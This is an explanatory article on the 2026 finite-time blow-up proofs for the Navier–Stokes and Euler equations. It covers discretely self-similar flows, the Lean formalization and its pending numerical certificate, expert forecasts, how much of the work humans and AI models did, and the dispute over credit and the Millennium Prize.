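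The new term on the right, $\partial_s P$, is the rate at which the magnified pressure changes. The pressure returns to its original value after every cycle, so wherever it changes, it must rise at some times and fall at others. While it rises, it can create a peak in Π, which the proof for a fixed shape ruled out.

Other theorems still limit what a discretely self-similar blow-up can look like. In 2003 Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák proved that a viscous flow remains smooth as long as the integral of $|u|^3$ over space stays bounded. A change of scale does not alter this integral, so for a discretely self-similar flow it has to be infinite, or the flow could not blow up. A speed that falls off like $c/|x|$ outside the core satisfies this requirement. If someone cuts the flow off at distance 1, the integral grows like

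$$2\pi c^3\,\log\frac{1}{T-t},$$

and so increases by about $14.5\,c^3$ each time the remaining time falls tenfold. This is slow growth, but it is unbounded, and the theorem no longer applies.

Chae and Wolf, and later Pineau and Vicol, also showed that λ cannot be too close to 1 if the speed satisfies their bound. None of these theorems excludes every discretely self-similar flow, and Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof uses a case they leave open.

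### The unforced Navier–Stokes proof

Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a smooth, viscous three-dimensional flow with no outside force can blow up in finite time. Faisal (2026), in the technology news report *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the paper is 79 pages long and covers both open space and a periodic box. The proof therefore disproves statements A and B of the Clay problem and establishes C and D.

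According to Tao, the strategy is to build an approximate discretely self-similar solution numerically and then use rigorous perturbation theory to turn it into an exact solution. He describes this as "one of the expected paths to this result". The equations include viscosity from the beginning, so the proof does not have to show that a blow-up without viscosity survives when viscosity is added. The scale symmetry of the equations requires lengths to shrink like $\sqrt{T-t}$ from cycle to cycle, which keeps the viscous term in proportion to the others. A search for such a flow therefore has to find λ, whereas the cylinder search had to find γ.

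The magnified flow that Tao describes cannot have an axis of symmetry if its speed stays bounded through each cycle. The real speed is then at most a constant times $(T-t)^{-1/2}$, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* recalls that Koch, Nadirashvili, Seregin and Šverák, and independently Chen, Strain, Tsai and Yau, developed the theory that excludes axisymmetric blow-up at this rate. The approximate solution therefore depends on three space variables and on the time within the cycle. At 100 points per variable, that is 100 million points, compared with 10,000 for a fixed profile in two variables. A less restrictive symmetry, such as a mirror plane, would reduce the number of points but would not remove a variable.

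Friction makes one part of the perturbation argument easier than in Chen and Hou's proof. If ν is 1 in the magnified units, friction damps a wave of length 0.1 at a rate of about 3,900, while the larger flow can strengthen the wave only at a rate comparable to that flow's velocity gradients. Very fine disturbances therefore die away, and if size is measured suitably, only finitely many coarse ones can grow. Euler flows have no friction, so Chen and Hou had to control fine disturbances another way.

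Some of the growing disturbances are harmless for any blow-up of this kind, because the disturbed flow still blows up at a slightly different time or place. In the magnified picture, the difference caused by a small change in the blow-up time grows like $1/(T-t)$, and the difference caused by a small change in location grows like $1/\sqrt{T-t}$. A discretely self-similar flow also has a shift that neither grows nor fades, since the cycle can start a little earlier or later. A proof has to allow for these shifts and adjust the starting flow to cancel any other growing disturbances.

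The starting flow also has to differ from the repeating pattern at large distances. If the speed falls off like $1/|x|$, the kinetic energy within distance $R$ is proportional to $R$, so the whole pattern has infinite energy. The Clay problem requires finite energy in open space, and a periodic box cannot contain the complete pattern. If the core's width is taken as $\sqrt{T-t}$, a change at distance 1 is 1,000 core widths away when $T-t=10^{-6}$ and 1,000,000 when $T-t=10^{-12}$. The change gets farther from the core in core widths, but the proof still has to bound the pressure it causes there.

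Faisal reports that, according to the paper, Alpöge and Buckmaster used Anthropic's Claude models at every stage of the work. Faisal also reports that other accounts credit OpenAI's Codex with generating some of the text and formal code. Buckmaster called the write-up "unpolished and heavily LLM-assisted". Tao found the general strategy broadly clear but wrote that the paper needed more work to become a proper, professionally written proof.

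Neither Tao nor Faisal mentions a physics-informed neural network, and Tao says only that the approximate solution was numerical. The theorem's validity does not depend on which method produced that solution. The proof would need the same bounds on the solution's residual and on the growth of disturbances for a neural network, a set of polynomials or a conventional simulation.

### The Lean proof and the numerical certificate

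The Lean formalization that Alpöge and Buckmaster released has roughly 600,000 lines in about 2,270 files, according to Faisal. It builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that people have already proved in Lean. It takes the existence of a particular numerical profile as an assumption. The complete argument therefore has two parts:

1. If a profile with the stated properties exists, some smooth, unforced Navier–Stokes flow blows up. Lean covers this part.
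2. Such a profile exists. The evidence for this part is a certificate, which consists of the numerical data for the profile, and a separate check of the data in 128-bit interval arithmetic.

On 21 November, Faisal reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster had released neither the certificate nor the interval-arithmetic check. The paper said that the certificate "will be released soon" and gave a cryptographic hash of it, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Once the file is public, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file is the one that existed in November, but the hash alone gives no information about the profile. According to the repository, its authors had patched the code on 20 November and had not rebuilt the patched package before release.

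The separation matters because the first part would remain true even if no suitable profile existed, so it cannot prove blow-up by itself, just as the correction rule for √2 is useless without a good enough first guess. The certificate lets other mathematicians recompute the bounds with their own software, so they do not need to trust the program that found the profile. If it is missing, they can still check how blow-up follows from the profile but have to rely on Alpöge and Buckmaster's calculation for the profile itself. OpenAI's forced proof avoids this gap because it does not start from numerical data.

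### Computer search and the route doubted in June

The June article in Scientific American argued that computers could handle only simplified flows, such as those with an axis of symmetry, and that studying these would not lead to a result for Navier–Stokes. The November proof is direct evidence against the first claim, because it starts from a computed flow that includes viscosity and, given the theorems on axisymmetric blow-up, almost certainly has no axis of symmetry.

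The second half is better supported. Wang and colleagues had hoped to find an unstable Euler profile in which friction would fade, and then add friction as a small correction. Alpöge and Buckmaster did not use that method, so their success gives no new reason to expect a Navier–Stokes blow-up from the cylinder profiles or any other smooth, axisymmetric Euler profile.

Like the earlier searches, these proofs relied on computing a pattern that repeats under magnification instead of simulating a flow until it blows up. For Navier–Stokes, the pattern had to go through a cycle instead of keeping a fixed shape.

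## What mathematicians predicted, and who supplied the ideas

Five mathematicians gave Scientific American their views for its June article. Such views can reflect experience not found in theorems, such as which methods have failed before, but they are evidence only about the question each expert was answering. Most of the five were discussing a single method or proof, whereas the article's conclusion was about AI in general.

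### Opinions about the method

Vlad Vicol of New York University, a coauthor of the February theorem, said of the numerical approach that "for axial symmetry, it would really require a miracle" to carry an Euler blow-up over to Navier–Stokes. Nobody had done that by November. OpenAI's viscous flow is only partly axisymmetric and has a force acting on it, and the unforced flow of November almost certainly has no axis of symmetry. Vicol and his coauthors also extended their theorem to many viscous flows in September, so the case for his opinion is stronger than it was in June.

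Vicol also said that a Navier–Stokes blow-up, if one existed, would need "some kind of interplay" between viscosity and the flow. Both later proofs fit this description, because viscosity stays in balance with the other terms until the blow-up. This was the most accurate forecast in the article, and it was supported by a theorem showing that viscosity cannot fade away and so must play a part.

He was more hopeful about the Euler equations. He thought the DeepMind program might find a blow-up in an infinite fluid, which would be "an incredible achievement". Another group, Ganeshram and colleagues, has since used a neural network to find a candidate, which remains unproved. OpenAI's agents proved that such a blow-up exists, without a neural-network search for a profile.

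Frank Merle was blunter: "The paper shows that the method, as it stands, does not work." He had used the same strategy himself, helping to prove that a viscous gas can implode by starting from a frictionless implosion. His verdict is correct for smooth, axisymmetric Euler profiles with friction added as a fading correction. It would be wrong if applied to all numerical searches, because Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof starts from a computed flow. The words "as it stands" suggest he meant the narrower claim.

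Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the search, told a colloquium in March that he wanted to find a blow-up and did not care "whether it's with or without AI", which he described as simply "a tool that allowed me to go farther". He did not claim that AI would succeed, but he did say that "the natural path to Navier-Stokes would be to go through Euler". OpenAI's run partly supports this, since its agents solved the Euler problem first. However, neither Navier–Stokes proof turns an Euler blow-up into a viscous one.

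Scott Armstrong, also of New York University, was speaking only of Shkoller's theorem when he said, "No one thought it would be possible to really prove this." He added that Shkoller appeared to have done it. The two independent proofs posted in May support the result. Armstrong's remark is relevant to AI only as an example of what one person could still do without it.

Shkoller made the boldest forecast of the five, predicting that his key insight would carry over to Navier–Stokes. So far it has not. The flows in the later proofs keep changing, as he thought a blow-up should, but none of those proofs uses his argument about the turnover of particles.

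Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that mathematicians believe no stable singularities exist for the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations without a boundary. This belief remains untested. Neither Shkoller's stability theorem, which covers only rough flows, nor OpenAI's unforced Euler proof settles it.

### Opinions about how soon

The article also mentioned "prominent mathematicians" who thought that success was close. They were right, but the article gave neither their names nor their reasons, so it is unclear whether they expected AI to make the difference. In September the Clay Mathematics Institute recalled an "increasing sense of anticipation", which it attributed to recent breakthroughs and to new technologies that speed up research. It wrote this after OpenAI's announcement, so hindsight may have influenced its account. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, lecture notes by Gómez-Serrano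 dated 2 June 2026, is better evidence of expectations at the time. It describes the problem as open but reports "major conceptual progress".

Mathematicians' expectations had changed a great deal within a decade. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine. He dated the change to Luo and Hou's 2013 simulation, the first claim of an Euler singularity he considered really serious. Even so, he told Scientific American that OpenAI's announcement left him "a little bit in shock".

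Terence Tao made the most specific forecast on the night of 7–8 September, after seeing Alpöge and Buckmaster's results with smooth forces. He wrote that their method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes with a smooth force, that a blow-up without any force should also be possible, and that both goals looked feasible in the near future. OpenAI announced a forced blow-up within a day, and the unforced proof followed less than eleven weeks later. Tao had much better evidence than anyone quoted in June, because he had already seen most of the decisive work on smooth forces.

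OpenAI did not expect the result either. It had its model attempt all six remaining Millennium problems, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of its researchers.

The June article quoted none of its five mathematicians as saying that AI in general would fail. The journalist was the one who claimed that the problem might need an understanding "too squishy" for any current AI. The article also did not mention Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose published method led to the September proofs, or the private work already under way. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* dates the start of Buckmaster and Alpöge's project to about a year before September. By June they had spent months using language models on the problem, which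 outsiders could not have taken into account.

### Who contributed what

The June article's subheading suggested "a more human path forward". The later proofs are hard to classify as human or AI work because people and language models contributed different things to each.

| Result in 2026 | Where the approach came from | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler from a rough start (March) | Shkoller | Wrote the proof | No role mentioned |
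| Porous medium with a smooth force (September) | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Adapted the approach and directed the models | Handled constants and drafted most of the text |
| Boussinesq and Euler with smooth forces (September) | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Chose the approach, then worked to understand and rewrite the proofs | Generated the first version of the proof |
| Euler without a force (September) | Agents, with published work to draw on | Chose the problem | Found the proof |
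| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force (September) | Agents, with a strategy close to published work | Moved agents to the problem and had their results pooled | Found the proof and formalized it in Lean |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (November) | A strategy that experts already expected to work | Led the project | Assisted heavily, in ways not yet clear |

The September proofs owe a great deal to an idea developed without AI. According to Quanta Magazine, Martínez-Zoroa introduced the techniques in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, when most work on blow-up was coming to depend on computers. His techniques did not use computers, which made him and his adviser, Córdoba, outsiders in the field. Córdoba likes to joke, "I don't use AI: I have Luis." Martínez-Zoroa said he had nothing against AI, but it did not suit the way he worked.

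*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, the porous-medium paper by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, describes the division of labor in unusual detail. The three had their own ideas for moving the construction to a periodic space and making the force smooth in time. They left the "delicate bookkeeping" of constants and orders of correction to Claude and Codex. Claude's first version, for the whole space, was too complicated and stayed closer to the original proof. They wrote most of the introduction themselves, and the models helped write the rest under their direction.

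For the Boussinesq and Euler equations, the models did more of the mathematics. The first proof Alpöge sent Buckmaster was generated by a language model, and Buckmaster called it "the most horrendous I have ever read". He said progress had been slow for most of the year before the breakthrough in August, which suggests that the models' main contribution was speed. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves", so he may have thought mathematicians could have completed the last step themselves, though nobody knows how long it would have taken.

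OpenAI's agents worked with much less mathematical guidance, but they had a stored copy of the internet and therefore access to the published papers. Four officers of the European Mathematical Society wrote in *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the solution "does not come out of a vacuum" and that its strategy is closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Charles Fefferman went further and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. In OpenAI's later account, people chose the problems and redirected the agents. This does not match an early report in Scientific American that the company had finished the work with a single prompt.

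The November proof connects these efforts with the search doubted in the June article. Buckmaster coauthored the 2022 neural-network paper on the cylinder problem with Gómez-Serrano and later collaborated with DeepMind. In July 2026 he gave the lecture on numerical profiles whose abstract theHigherGeometer quoted. In September he published proofs built from layers, and in November he published one built from a numerical solution. He evidently regarded neural networks, language models and analysis by hand as compatible.

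A human idea was therefore essential to the proofs with smooth forces, and human knowledge of numerical methods probably helped with the November proof. But once the models improved, people no longer had to supply each step of the argument. It is harder to tell how far this applies to the November proof, because Tao's description, "heavy AI usage", could mean anything from drafting to finding the central estimate.

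### What the surfing story can show

The June article's only direct evidence that a feel for water helps with the equations is Shkoller's own story. He told Scientific American that he had the idea in October 2025, while a torn muscle kept him out of the sea, and that he spent the next week sketching it for 12 hours a day. The proof he posted in March 2026 is more than 100 pages long.

There is no reason to doubt the story, and it fits the mathematics. Shkoller's proof follows moving particles rather than tracking the flow at fixed points, a natural choice for someone picturing a wave from within. But he did not get the exact mechanism from that picture. He suspected that the turnover of fluid caused the blow-up, but it delays it. The image may have led him to a useful way of describing the flow, though he still needed months of analysis to work out how the flow behaves.

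The story is weak evidence about discovery in general. It is a single case, and it reached the press because the proof appeared to succeed. To judge whether such images help, one would also need to know how often they fail to produce a result and how many discoveries are made without them. Chen, and Shao and colleagues, reached the same threshold two months after Shkoller, using the self-similar shapes that he thought failed to capture what mattered.

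OpenAI's run is also a single case, but its failures are easier to count because it attempted six Millennium problems and had produced a solution to one by 8 September. Neither case compares people and AI on the same problem under the same conditions, so neither can show that one has an ability the other lacks.

### The dispute over credit

Alpöge and Buckmaster had used OpenAI's Codex for their drafts. Buckmaster said OpenAI started its own effort only after information about their work had reached the company. He asked whether the model had access to their Codex sessions or had trained on them. According to The Pioneer, he said OpenAI did not answer the question about training but told him that the model did not look up user data. He added that he was not accusing anyone. According to Axios, he also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, had pushed to remove Alpöge as an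 author because Alpöge works for Anthropic, a competitor.

OpenAI denied the allegations about the proof's origins. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," Bubeck told reporters, according to Scientific American. OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. It also recognized the pair's priority for the Euler result with a smooth force.

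Both sides agree that a rumor connected with Alpöge and Buckmaster prompted OpenAI's effort. Even without any mathematics, such a rumor is useful because it suggests that a problem is within reach. The two sides disagree about whether any of the pair's ideas also reached the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", while Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. A similarity would not prove copying, since both groups could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. OpenAI also says it assigned agents to all four statements of the Clay problem, two of which allow a force.

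The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* sensibly points out that no Lean check can settle where the ideas came from, because outsiders cannot inspect the training process. It is less convincing when it treats OpenAI's offer to recognize the pair's priority as a sign that the allegation had some basis. OpenAI says it made that offer after finishing its Lean check on 6 September, which was before Buckmaster's public statement.

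The European Mathematical Society celebrated the result but raised a different concern about fairness. The model that found the proof was internal to OpenAI, so most mathematicians had no chance to use it. The society called this a major problem for open science.

### Whether the proofs taught anyone anything

Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the September theorems but no explanation of them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reported that some mathematicians were excited, while others feared that AI would weaken human understanding and effort. Buckmaster apologized for the state of his papers with Alpöge and wrote that one of them "can only be described as AI slop".

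The writing was poor partly because the pair released the text earlier than planned, when word of their work spread. Tao reported that the introduction to the Boussinesq paper was already in good shape, and that Buckmaster had explained the paper's main ideas to him in a half-hour phone call. So at least one author understood the strategy well enough to teach it, though Tao still needed more time to absorb the details.

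*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that checking an AI-made formalization in Lean does not guarantee that the proof in ordinary language is correct. The theorem may be true even if a step in the written proof is wrong or missing, and that error would mislead a student trying to learn from the proof.

Readable accounts followed over the next few months, including Zheng's October version of OpenAI's unforced Euler proof. On 20 November Tao described Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu's own unforced Euler proof as human-readable. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren's shorter version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, appeared about eleven weeks after the announcement. Its main part is about 115 pages, compared with 166 for OpenAI's whole manuscript.

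These later papers weaken the complaint that AI proofs teach nothing. People studied the September arguments, removed unnecessary steps and identified which parts mattered. AI sometimes helped with the explaining too. Lei and Ren acknowledge using AI tools to help prepare and polish the text of *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), the second half of their exposition. But the complaint was fair about some of the first papers, and this kind of work takes longer than producing a proof. OpenAI's agents found their proof in less than four days, while the unforced Navier–Stokes paper still had no proper write-up in late November.

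### The prize

OpenAI does not intend to claim the million-dollar prize. It said its goal was to report on its models' progress. The Next Web took the decision as a sign that the company doubted whether a blow-up with a force met the prize's criteria, but statement C of the problem explicitly allows a smooth force. Fefferman, who wrote that statement, told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved".

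Others thought the force made the solution less satisfying. In September, Scientific American reported that most experts state the problem without a force and that some might regard the proof as exploiting a loophole. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the forced version less interesting and says that mathematicians expected it to be much easier. The November proof meets this objection because its blow-up needs no force.

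The Clay Mathematics Institute has not said which proof, if any, might earn the prize. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, a published solution must first withstand at least two years of scrutiny, so none of these proofs can win the prize before September 2028. In its latest statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute acknowledges that the rules date from a time when computer verification was far less developed, but it stands by their principles and the unhurried process. Those principles concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", so a Lean check alone would not be enough.
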